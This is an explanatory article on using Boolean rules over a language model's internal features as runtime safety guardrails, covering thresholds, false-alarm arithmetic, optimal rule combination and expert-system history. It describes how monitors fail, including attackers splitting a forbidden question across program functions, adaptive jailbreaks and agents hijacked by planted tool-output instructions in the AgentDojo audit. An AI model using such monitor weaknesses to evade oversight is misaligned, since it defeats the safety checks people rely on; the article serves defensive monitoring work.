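# Boolean rules over a language model's internal features as runtime guardrails

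## What a Boolean rule over internal features is

A Boolean rule guardrail is a safety check that runs alongside a large language model. It measures a few signals inside the model, turns each into a yes or no, and acts when a logical formula over those answers is true. For example, *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) gives a rule against phishing that triggers a refusal if the model is creating content for someone and that content directs its reader to click, to grant something or to supply personal information. The usual alternative is a learned classifier, which learns how to combine signals by training on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

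People can read a rule and change it by hand, which is much of its appeal. Whether rules are more robust or more brittle than learned classifiers depends on what "robust" means and on how much the two differ, which is less than their names suggest.

### From an activation to an action

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, each vector has 3,584 entries and there are 42 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 4,200 vectors. The model needs these vectors anyway to choose its next token, so a monitor that reuses them can run with little extra computation. They are harder to interpret, because a single entry rarely corresponds to a concept a person would recognise, as *GateWatch* (Spanioli and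 David, 2026) notes.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a tool for studying a network's layers. A linear probe multiplies every entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Safety teams have since used probes as alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compare the probe's score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system can take a protective measure instead of continuing the reply.

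A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to turn an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. Each position in the list is a feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to multiply the activation by a matrix, add a constant, apply a simple nonlinear function, and train the network to rebuild the activation accurately under a constraint that keeps most features at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that features found this way are easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. The SAEs that Spanioli and David compare against have about 16,000 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. A person or, more often, another language model then labels each feature based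 on the text that activates it most. These labels are guesses, and Spanioli and David warn that some are vague and a few are wrong. Features can also come from sources other than SAEs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that certain individual neurons form a feature basis as sparse as an SAE's.

An example in *GateWatch* traces one signal through a spam monitor from start to finish. The text is "Get your free prize", and the monitor uses two features, one that responds to offers and one that responds to personal address.

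1. At the token "prize", a layer of the model produces an activation, h.
2. The monitor multiplies h by the weights w belonging to the offer feature and adds a constant b. It can skip the SAE's other features.
3. It compares the result with a threshold τ. If w·h + b > τ, the feature has fired on this token.
4. The trigger "an offer has appeared somewhere in the text" becomes true.
5. The rule combines triggers. One that fits the illustration is "an offer anywhere AND NOT a personal address at the last token". It comes out true here, and the monitor flags the message. "Thanks, John" ends with a name, so the monitor lets it pass.

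A trigger can also come from a trained concept detector, which is a probe for something like "making a threat" with its own threshold. Either way, somebody has to choose the threshold. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried high percentiles of each feature's past values, the mean plus a few standard deviations, and the highest recorded value. Spanioli and David use the threshold supplied with the SAE.

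Designers decide separately what the system does when a rule comes true. It can stop the model, replace the reply with a scripted refusal, or send the exchange for review. It can also steer the model towards a safe answer by changing its activations or the probabilities of the next words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a first classifier that takes little compute refuses nothing itself, but passes suspicious exchanges, roughly a tenth of the traffic, to a stronger classifier. That rate would be far too high for a rule that ended conversations, so whether a rule fires too often depends on the action attached to it.

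### AND, OR, NOT and counting

A AND B is true when both triggers are true. A OR B is true when at least one of them is true. NOT A is true when A is false. A counting rule is true when at least k of its n triggers are true, so OR is the case k = 1 and AND is the case k = n.

Aswal and Hudelot write their general blocking rule as an OR of clauses, where each clause is a group of triggers joined by AND. The phishing rule multiplies out to (creating content AND click) OR (creating content AND grant) OR (creating content AND personal information). Each clause describes one way an exchange can be harmful, and the rule fires if any clause is true. If NOT is also available, this form can express every yes/no function of the triggers, because a rule writer could write a separate clause for each combination that should fire the rule. That is impractical with 20 triggers, which have about a million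 combinations.

### The time step

The formula "A AND B" leaves something out. Activations arrive token by token, so a trigger is true or false at some particular token, and the author still has to decide what makes it true of a text. Take a text of six tokens, with A true on tokens 2 and 5 and B true on token 4 alone:

| Reading of "A AND B" | Result |
|---|---|
| Both true at the last token | False |
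| Both true on the same token | False |
| Each true at some token so far | True from token 4 onwards |
| Both true within the latest two tokens | True at token 5 only |
| A true at least twice so far, B at least once | True from token 5 onwards |

These are five different rules. Requiring two triggers to be true on the same token is stricter than requiring both to be true somewhere in the text, because they are often true only on different tokens. Counting rules can also apply to a single token or to the whole text. Aswal and Hudelot tested one rule that requires several different features to fire on a single token, and another that counts every firing in the prompt, so one feature firing ten times can satisfy the second rule by itself.

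In the spam example, the outcome depends on which tokens the rule checks. The word "your" activates the personal-address feature but isn't the last word, so a rule that looked for a personal address at any token would not have flagged the spam. Spanioli and David offer each feature in three versions (fires at the last token, fires anywhere, fires at least twice) and use labelled data to choose among them. Of the features in the resulting rules, 61% were in one of the two versions that look beyond the last token.

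Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let the window cover the entire conversation, so once a trigger becomes true, it stays true. This makes it possible to catch a scam whose parts are many messages apart, but it also gives every trigger more chances to become true by accident as the conversation grows. Learned monitors face a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues train their probes on scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens so that one unusually high score doesn't flag a whole exchange.

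NOT causes a problem when the guardrail runs during generation. In the six-token text, "A so far AND NOT B so far" is true at token 2 and false from token 4. A guardrail that stops the model the first time its rule comes true would cut off the reply at token 2, even though the rule is false for the complete text.

### How far a rule differs from a linear classifier

If a true trigger counts as 1 and a false one as 0, an AND of n triggers tests whether their sum is at least n, and an OR tests whether it is at least 1. Both are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, and here every weight is 1. *Linear Threshold Circuits*, a Caltech course note by Vincent, works through both cases. A counting rule is the same test with a threshold of k.

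Unequal weights cover more rules. A AND (B OR C) is the test 2A + B + C ≥ 3, and A AND NOT B is A − B ≥ 1. The phishing rule also works, with a weight of 3 on "creating content", a weight of 1 on each of the three directives, and a threshold of 4. Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018) state in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* that a formula that mentions each trigger once is linear exactly when it can be built by attaching one trigger at a time with AND or OR. Many of the rules a person would write by hand have this form.

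A weighted sum with a threshold can't express (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Suppose it could, with weights a, b, c and d and an alarm that fires whenever the total exceeds t. The alarm must fire when only A and B are true and when only C and D are true, so a + b > t and c + d > t, which add up to a + b + c + d > 2t. It must not fire when only A and C are true or when only B and D are true, so a + c ≤ t and b + d ≤ t, which add up to a + b + c + d ≤ 2t. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist. "Exactly one of A and B", the example that Spanioli and David use, fails for the same reason. Firing when either is true alone requires a > t and b > t, so a + b > 2t. Not firing when neither or both are true requires 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t, so a + b ≤ 2t.

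A Boolean rule can separate some cases that a linear classifier can't. Suppose A with B is one kind of fraud and C with D is another, while the mixed pairs are innocent. Any linear classifier over these four triggers that catches both frauds must also flag A with C or B with D, but a Boolean rule can flag only the frauds. Of the 65,536 possible yes/no functions of four triggers, only 1,882 can be computed by a linear classifier, though few of the others look like rules a person would want to write.

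Any classifier, linear or not, is a Boolean function if its inputs are all yes/no triggers and its output is a yes or a no, however its weights were set. Spanioli and David fit a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to triggers, round its weights to whole numbers, and use chip-design software to convert the rounded classifier into logic gates that give exactly the same answers. Before pruning, these circuits average 6,157 gates, so a Boolean classifier can still be unreadable.

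They also trained a logistic regression, boosted decision trees, a small neural network and a single decision tree on the features chosen for their small five-gate rules. Over 24 tasks, these models averaged between 80.39% and 80.61% accuracy, compared with 80.49% for the rules. Using a Boolean rule therefore made almost no difference to accuracy in this comparison, although the other models were limited to features picked by the rules' own selection procedure.

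Rules and learned classifiers differ mainly in two ways. The first is whether a person with a policy in mind chooses how to combine the signals or a procedure fits the combination to labelled data. Spanioli and David's rules use AND and OR gates but are fitted to data. The second is that rules apply a threshold to each signal, which discards information. With a threshold of 1, feature values of 1.01 and 9 both count as true, while 0.99 counts as false. If A is 9 and B is 0.99, the rule A AND B doesn't fire, whereas a probe that adds the raw values could let A's high value make up for B's near miss. Thresholds can also help, because they prevent one extremely large value from outweighing all the other signals.

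Keeping only a few triggers loses more information. Spanioli and David describe two prompts with opposite labels whose eight triggers are 01010011 and 01010000. If the monitor keeps only the first four, both prompts become 0101, and no rule or classifier can get both right. In their task of spotting sadness in tweets, such collisions affected 95% of examples when the monitor used 8 triggers and 0.2% when it used 128. A rule short enough to read may therefore use too few triggers to separate the cases.

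### Two precursors

Engineers were monitoring neural networks with Boolean patterns before anyone proposed doing so for chatbots. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor meant to warn when an image network in a car receives inputs unlike its training data. To build it, Cheng and colleagues ran the training images through the network again and, for each image it classified correctly, recorded which neurons in one layer were on (output above zero) and which were off. The monitor stores these patterns for each class and raises a warning when a new image produces a pattern that isn't stored. Each stored pattern is equivalent to joining all the layer's neurons with AND, with NOT in front of those that are off. The stored patterns are joined with OR, and the monitor warns when the resulting expression is false. The expression therefore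 describes normal activations, unlike a guardrail rule, which describes forbidden ones.

Exact matching was far too strict. On traffic signs, a monitor for the stop-sign class found unseen patterns in 32.92% of images, although the network misclassified only 3.27%. To reduce false warnings, a relaxed monitor also accepts any pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a few neurons. On handwritten digits, where the network's error rate was 1.19%, allowing two differences cut the share of images with a warning from 7.66% to 0.6% and raised the share of warnings that coincided with a real error from 10.70% to 31.66%. Those figures imply that the relaxed monitor caught only about 16% of the network's errors, compared with roughly 69% for the strict one.

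*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) later extended the idea by replacing each neuron's single on/off bit with several bits, enough to record which interval its value falls in. This keeps some of the information that a single threshold discards. According to the review *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a team from universities and industry later used binary patterns in state-of-the-art detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

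The interpretability company Goodfire sold something close to a rule language for language models. In December 2024 it launched Ember, a programming interface to the SAE features of two Llama models. Goodfire suggested using Ember to detect the pattern of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) and then turn up the model's refusal feature. According to the documentation as of October 2025, developers could write conditions such as "whale feature above 0.75" and join them with AND and OR. A true condition could abort generation, change the strength of other features or call the developer's own code. In the worked example, the model talks like a pirate whenever whales come up. Developers could also compare two features with each other, which fixed thresholds don't allow.

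Goodfire no longer offers the interface. In a February 2026 update to its post *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, the company announced that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. It now offers access on request to Silico, a platform for understanding and debugging AI models.

### Four senses of robustness

Two rates measure how well a guardrail performs on a given set of cases. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags. A detector with a graded score also has an AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A yes/no rule has no graded score, so it has a single TPR and FPR, which its owner can change only by changing a threshold, a count or the formula. "Robust" has at least four meanings, depending on what changes after testing.

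False alarms are stable if the FPR stays the same when harmless traffic changes, such as when users bring new topics, new formats or much longer documents. This matters because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is usually tiny, so even a small rise in the FPR can produce far more false alarms than there are real cases. Kramár and colleagues tested for this with long prompts from ordinary traffic, which they kept out of the training data, and found that one existing probe design fired too often on long inputs.

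Harmful traffic can also change without anyone trying to beat this particular guardrail. Detection of unfamiliar variants means the TPR doesn't drop much when a known kind of harm takes a form that the rule's author or the training set didn't include, such as a request spread over several turns.

Resistance to deliberate evasion is a harder standard, because the attacker tries things, sees what gets through and adapts. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. A guardrail that does well on unfamiliar variants may still fail against attackers who adapt. The new probe designs of Kramár and colleagues coped with long prompts, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

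Finally, the owner can change the model or the rules. Retraining the model shifts its activations, so the old weights and thresholds may no longer fit. Spanioli and David's method needs an SAE trained for the model it monitors. Rozenfeld and colleagues keep their rules and training examples as text, so a team can run the examples through a new model, retrain the detectors and keep the rules as they are. When policies change, the owner can edit the rules with a guarantee that retraining a classifier generally doesn't give. Adding a clause to an OR of clauses can only add alarms, and adding a trigger to an existing clause can only remove them.

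## How false alarms and misses combine

Adding a trigger to a clause removes both real and false alarms, while adding a clause to a rule adds both. Whether either change helps depends on how often the triggers make the same mistake on the same text.

Suppose a phishing rule has three triggers, each with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%. A is true when the text claims to come from a bank, B when it presses the reader to act quickly, and C when it asks for personal details.

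### Independent errors

Two triggers make independent errors if, among harmful texts, knowing whether one is true is no help in guessing the other, and the same holds among harmless texts. (Over all traffic taken together they are still correlated, because both are true more often on harmful text.)

If A and B fire independently on harmful texts, with TPRs a and b, then A AND B has a TPR of ab. A OR B misses a harmful text only when both triggers miss it, so its TPR is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or a + b − ab. The same formulas give the FPRs if the triggers also fire independently on harmless texts, with a and b standing for the two FPRs.

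For the phishing rule, A AND B AND C has a TPR of 0.95³, or 85.7%, and an FPR of 0.02³, or 0.0008%. Joining the triggers with OR instead raises these to 99.99% and 5.9%. A counting rule that requires any two of the three has a TPR of 99.3% and an FPR of 0.12%.

On these numbers, the AND looks worthwhile. It loses about a tenth of a single trigger's detections but removes all but one in 2,500 of its false alarms. Long clauses are less attractive because every extra trigger can miss a harmful text. An AND of ten such triggers would catch only 59.9% of harmful texts.

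### What holds without independence

Some limits hold however the errors are related. An AND can't be true more often than its rarer trigger, so its rate is at most min(a, b). A is false on 1 − a of texts and B on 1 − b, so at least one of them is false on at most (1 − a) + (1 − b). Both are therefore true on at least max(0, a + b − 1). An OR is true at least as often as its more common trigger and at most as often as the two rates added together, so its rate is between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b).

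With three triggers, the lower limit for the AND becomes a + b + c − 2. A similar count gives the limits for the two-of-three rule. Each false alarm requires at least two triggers to fire falsely, and the three triggers' FPRs add up to 3 × 2% = 6%, so the rule's FPR is at most 3%. This limit is higher than the 2% FPR of each trigger.

| Rule | TPR if independent | TPR limits | FPR if independent | FPR limits |
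|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 95% | | 2% | |
| All three (AND) | 85.7% | 85% to 95% | 0.0008% | 0% to 2% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 92.5% to 100% | 0.12% | 0% to 3% |
| Any one (OR) | 99.99% | 95% to 100% | 5.9% | 2% to 6% |

Assuming independence makes little difference to the AND's predicted misses, because its TPR can vary by only ten percentage points, but it makes a large difference to predicted false alarms. The AND's predicted FPR of 0.0008% is near the bottom of its possible range, and the top is 2,500 times higher. If the triggers tend to raise false alarms together, the true FPR will be higher than predicted. The OR's predicted FPR is close to its worst case, and the same tendency would make the true rate lower than predicted.

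### The base rate

Whether an FPR of 0.5% is acceptable depends on how rare harm is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated this effect for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A small site with about two dozen users might log 1,000,000 records a day, or 100,000 groups of ten. If it has two break-in attempts a day and each affects ten records, 2 of those 100,000 groups are hostile. A detector that checked each group and caught both attempts, with an FPR of 1 in 100,000, would raise about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If its FPR were 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of all alarms would be real.

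Lowering the TPR does far less damage. At the stricter FPR, 58% of the alarms from a detector that caught only 70% of attempts would still be correct. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems more than their ability to recognise attacks does. Part of the reason is that people lose faith in unreliable alarms. Studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people do so well before half of an alarm's warnings are false.

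The same arithmetic applies to a guardrail and is easiest to follow in odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the prior odds that the text is harmful, multiplied by TPR/FPR. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A single phishing trigger multiplies them by 95/2 = 47.5, raising them to about 1 to 210. If three independent triggers with the same rates all fire, they multiply the prior odds by 47.5³, or about 107,000, raising them to roughly 11 to 1 in favour of a real alarm.

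Now suppose all three triggers are true on 0.5% of harmless texts instead of 0.0008%. The factor drops to 171 and the odds to about 1 to 58. The table shows the results for a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful.

| Rule | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 95 | about 20,000 | 0.5% |
| AND, independent errors | 86 | 8 | 91% |
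| AND, true joint FPR of 0.5% | 86 | about 5,000 | 1.7% |
| Any two of three, independent errors | 99 | about 1,200 | 8% |
| OR, independent errors | 100 | about 59,000 | 0.2% |

At a joint FPR of 0.5%, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real even if the rule caught every harmful exchange. Joining the three triggers with AND still cuts false alarms to a quarter of what one trigger produces, but multiplying their FPRs would give a rate 625 times lower than the joint FPR.

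In the two-of-three row, the more general rule catches 13 more harmful exchanges than the independent AND but raises almost 1,200 more false alarms. Axelsson (1999) similarly warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that widening a hand-written attack pattern to catch more variations immediately raises the risk of false alarms.

### Why triggers on one topic fire together

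A, B and C can have a joint FPR of 0.5% without being extremely correlated. If A is true on 2% of harmless texts, B is true on half of those, and C is true on half of the texts where A and B are both true, then all three are true on 2% × ½ × ½ = 0.5% of harmless texts. If A, B and C were independent, both of those fractions would be 2% instead of half.

A shared topic is an obvious reason for triggers to raise false alarms together. Suppose that 1% of harmless exchanges are about bank scams, such as a customer asking whether an email is genuine or a trainer writing a mock phishing message for staff. Each trigger is true on 80% of these exchanges and on 1.2% of all other harmless ones, which gives each an overall FPR of 2.0%, as before. Suppose also that errors are independent within each of the two groups. The AND then fires on 0.8³, or 51%, of the scam-related exchanges and on almost none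 of the others. Its FPR over all harmless traffic is 0.51%, and nearly all of its false alarms affect people who had a good reason to discuss scams.

This makes the AND's FPR less stable than that of its parts. If a wave of bank fraud raises the share of scam-related exchanges from 1% to 3%, a single trigger's FPR rises from 2.0% to 3.6%, while the AND's triples to 1.5%. Testing only on harmless text unrelated to scams would give the AND an FPR of about 0.0002%, which is roughly 3,000 times too low. Harmless examples on the same subject as the harm are therefore the most important ones for testing a rule.

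Studies of SAE features support the general idea. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran 50,000 documents through the small model Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired in the same block of 256 tokens. When they used only this data to sort the features into two groups, one group was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose features split mainly into one group active on short messages and dialogue and another active on long scientific papers.

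At a finer scale, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how often pairs of features fired within 16 tokens of each other and compared the count with chance. In three groups they picked as illustrations (sports, clinical studies and family), features from the same group fired close together far more often than chance, while features from different groups rarely did. They also found that when one document ended and another began, a feature's usual partners were more active if the new document continued the old subject than if it changed it, a difference that lasted up to 256 tokens. Random features that fired equally often showed no such difference.

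There is also a theoretical argument that features can overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives the SAE training objective from a topic model, a statistical model that treats each text as a mixture of themes. The paper interprets SAE features as components of those themes. If so, three features from one theme are partly redundant when a rule joins them.

Both counts of how often features fire together come from ordinary documents, not from safety triggers on harmless traffic. They give good reason to distrust the product formula, but they can't be used to predict how wrong it will be for a particular rule. The overlap could also differ for concept detectors that a team trains one by one. The only safe way to find the joint rate is to run the whole rule on harmless text and measure it.

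### Many rules and many chances

A guardrail usually has a rule for each kind of harm and raises an alarm if any of them fires, so the whole set is one large OR. With fifty rules, each with a false positive rate of 0.5% and independent errors, the set flags 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, of harmless exchanges. The rate would be as low as 0.5% if all fifty rules misfired on the same texts, and as high as 25% if no two misfired on the same text. Rules about unrelated harms will mostly misfire on different texts, so the true rate is likely to be in the upper part of that range. In an extreme case, Aswal and Hudelot's OR over 134 features flagged 92.8% of harmful prompts and 91.2% of harmless ones.

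Even if each of the fifty rules had the optimistic FPR of 0.0008%, the set would raise about 400 false alarms per million exchanges instead of 8. With the same 86 real detections, the share of real alarms would fall from 91% to about 18%. The upper limit for an OR still lets designers set a false-alarm budget without assuming independence. Keeping each of the fifty rules' FPR below 0.002% keeps the FPR of the whole set below 0.1%.

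Checking every reply in a conversation has the same effect as adding rules, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies the OR formula to this case. If the FPR at each check is p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 5% per check becomes 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Without independence, the rate over ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A conversation tends to stay on one subject, so its false alarms probably cluster. Fewer users would then see a false alarm than the formula predicts, but those who did would see several.

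Errors combine differently in rules that remember earlier triggers, as GAVEL's usually do. Suppose each of the three phishing triggers has an FPR of 2% per message, with independent errors, in a harmless conversation of twenty messages. If all three must fire on the same message, the rule has a 0.016% chance of firing at some point in the conversation. If they can fire on different messages, each has a 33% chance of firing at least once, and the chance that all three do is 3.7%. The longer memory makes a false alarm about 230 times more likely, even though the formula is still A AND B AND C.

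### Gao's audit of alarm thresholds

Gao (Alibaba Cloud) checked whether monitors that do well in the usual tests would also make good alarms. The monitors were learned probes and text classifiers, not Boolean rules, but the problems Gao found concern thresholds and sample sizes, which matter for rules too.

Gao tested the monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools and some of the text they return contains instructions planted by an attacker. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The monitor read the agent's activations after it received the planted text but before it acted, and predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor fired on any attempt that turned out safe, and as a detection if it fired on any attempt that turned out unsafe. Gao set the thresholds on separate data before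 looking at the test cases.

A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But at the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and it raised no false alarms. AUROC compares every harmful example with every harmless one, so it can be high even if a few harmless examples outscore all the harmful ones. A strict threshold has to be higher than nearly all the harmless scores, so those few examples can push it above every harmful score.

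Other monitors in the same test had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms. With thresholds meant for a 10% FPR, one that read only the last token's activation flagged 18.7% of harmless cases, and one that combined this activation with features of the text flagged 20.0%. A monitor that used only the text also flagged 20.0%, so the problem isn't specific to activations. Gao calculated that if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold, 14 or more false alarms among the 75 harmless cases (the 18.7% result) would occur by chance only 0.17% of the time, so the two sets of cases evidently differed.

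Gao had planned for at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt but got 38, so he classed the test as having insufficient support. Still, a monitor that caught more than about 8% of such cases would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 38. On two other benchmarks, adding activations to text features raised detection at the 5% setting, from 37.8% to 64.2% for recognising high-stakes requests and from 61.3% to 71.9% for predicting refusals. Activation monitors can clearly be useful, but the audit shows that a high AUROC doesn't establish that a monitor will work at the FPR its owner can accept.

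A Boolean rule has no AUROC, but it needs as much harmless test data as any other alarm. Gao shows that at least 59 independent harmless cases are needed to certify, with 95% confidence, that any threshold has an FPR of at most 5%. The strictest threshold that the data can justify is the highest score among the harmless cases. If its true FPR were above 5%, the m cases would all have come from the lower 95% of harmless scores. The probability of that is at most 0.95^m, which first falls below 5% at m = 59. In a fourth benchmark, built on web-browsing tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold and therefore did not set one.

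The same formula applies to a fixed rule that never fires during testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the phishing AND has an FPR of at most 0.0008% would take about 374,000 independent harmless exchanges without an alarm. Refuting that figure takes far fewer exchanges. If the true FPR is 0.5%, a test on 1,000 harmless exchanges should produce about five alarms and has a 99% chance of producing at least one. This test works only if the sample contains a realistic proportion of scam-related exchanges.

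### The best possible combination

For any limit on the FPR, the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) gives the combination of triggers that catches the largest share of harmful texts. With three triggers, a text shows one of eight patterns, from all false to all true. Flagging a pattern raises the FPR by the share of harmless texts that show it, and raises the detection rate by the share of harmful texts that do. The best rule therefore ranks the patterns by their likelihood ratio, the second share divided by the first, and flags them from the highest ratio down until it reaches the FPR limit. If flagging every text with the next pattern would exceed the limit, the rule can flag a random fraction of them.

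In the phishing example with independent errors, the likelihood ratio is about 107,000 when all three triggers are true, 115 when two are, 0.12 when one is and 0.0001 when none is. The best rule at the strictest FPR limit is the AND. As the limit loosens, the best rule becomes any two of three, and then the OR. No learned classifier that uses only these three triggers can outperform these rules at the same FPRs, however much data it trains on.

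*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) proves a general version of this. If the errors are independent and every trigger is true more often on harmful text than on harmless text, then AND and OR are always among the best rules. Between those two extremes, the best rule is a linear classifier. This is because, with independent errors, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for each trigger. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and comparing the ratio with a threshold is equivalent to comparing a weighted sum of the triggers with another threshold. The weights are equal only if the triggers are equally good, so an unweighted counting rule performs worse than a weighted one when one trigger is much more reliable than the rest.

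When triggers aren't independent, a formula that looks sensible can be the wrong one. Barreno and colleagues give an example with two triggers, both more common in harmful texts. Trigger A is true on 70% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless ones, and trigger B on 42.5% and 40%. A AND B catches 32.5% of harmful texts at an FPR of 10%, while A AND NOT B catches 37.5% at the same FPR. This happens because, among texts where A is true, B is slightly more common in the harmless ones, which an author can't discover by looking at each trigger separately.

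In the second example, the best rule at an FPR of 20% fires when both triggers are true or when neither is, and catches 70% of harmful texts. A OR B does worse than guessing, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 90%. A linear classifier over the two triggers can't express "both or neither", for the same reason it can't express "exactly one", so learning its weights from data wouldn't help here. A Boolean rule with the right formula would be optimal.

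Any yes/no test on triggers is a Boolean function, so some Boolean rule always matches the best test, apart from the random flagging. Three triggers allow 256 rules, of which at most nine are ever needed. Finding the best rule is difficult because it requires the frequency of each trigger pattern in harmful and in harmless text, and the number of patterns doubles with each trigger. Barreno and colleagues could handle 20 classifiers in under a minute, but they estimated that 40 would take almost a year and a half. Many patterns also appear rarely or never in a training set, so their frequencies are hard to estimate. Khreich, Granger and colleagues (2010) reported in *Boolean Combination of Classifiers in the ROC Space* that a shortcut for choosing the combination from data did significantly better than plain AND and OR, especially when training data was limited and mostly from one class.

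Correlation doesn't always change the best formula. In the scam-topic example, with a joint FPR of 0.51%, the likelihood ratios fall to about 167 for three true triggers and 32 for two, but their order stays the same. The AND is still the best rule at that FPR, so retraining or rewriting the combination gains nothing. A fourth trigger that separates scams from talk about scams would help. Suppose trigger D is true on 90% of the scam-related harmless exchanges and 2% of the harmful ones, and its errors are independent of the other three triggers' errors within each group. The rule A AND B AND C AND NOT D then has a TPR of 84% and an FPR of about 0.05%, and the share of real alarms rises from 1.7% to about 14%.

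The lemma also applies to the raw feature values, and a classifier that uses them can outperform a Boolean rule. Thresholds discard information, so the best test on the triggers is never better than the best test on the raw values, and it is worse whenever the size of a value helps to distinguish harmful from harmless text. A rule can recover some of the loss by using several thresholds on the same feature. Barreno and colleagues allow for this by treating each setting of an adjustable classifier as a separate classifier. However, each added threshold also adds patterns whose frequencies must be estimated.

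## Expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

An expert system is a program that makes decisions by applying if–then rules taken from human specialists. The belief that hand-written rules are brittle comes largely from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, of which MYCIN and XCON are the best documented. Their builders got the rules by questioning specialists rather than by fitting them to labelled data, and corrected the rules when the program got a case wrong.

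### MYCIN

MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes a version with 200 rules, and by 1978 MYCIN had almost 500. Each rule joins its conditions with AND, and a condition can itself join alternatives with OR. Rules with the same conclusion act as an OR, like the clauses of a guardrail rule.

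Under one MYCIN rule, an organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if it is gram-negative (a staining test result), rod-shaped and aerobic. MYCIN stored each fact with a certainty factor between −1 (disproved) and 1 (certain), and most conditions counted as true if the factor was above 0.2. If the three factors are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, all three conditions pass and the rule fires. MYCIN multiplies the lowest factor, 0.6, by the strength the expert gave the rule, 0.8, so the conclusion gets a certainty of 0.48. If the third factor had been 0.2, the rule would not have fired. MYCIN therefore had hard thresholds, as a guardrail does, but it kept some information about how far each condition was above its threshold.

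MYCIN also had more than one kind of NOT. One was true only if the evidence counted against a fact (a certainty factor below −0.2), while another was also true if there was too little evidence either way. NOT in a guardrail rule has only the second, weaker meaning, because when a trigger is false, the concept may be absent or the detector may have missed it.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a physician who didn't know its rules. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for the same cases. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions, MYCIN's, and the treatment each patient had received. The raters didn't know who had written each prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a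 program.

The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student. MYCIN and three of the faculty members covered every treatable infection. In the three cases where its prescription lacked majority approval, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half the raters preferred a combination of drugs.

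MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The study also tested MYCIN within its own domain, on case summaries that people had prepared. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book by MYCIN's builders, the team never ran its planned trial on hospital wards, and it retired the infectious disease rules in 1978.

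### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. DEC had failed several times to automate this with conventional software. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University succeeded with a rule system called R1, later known as XCON.

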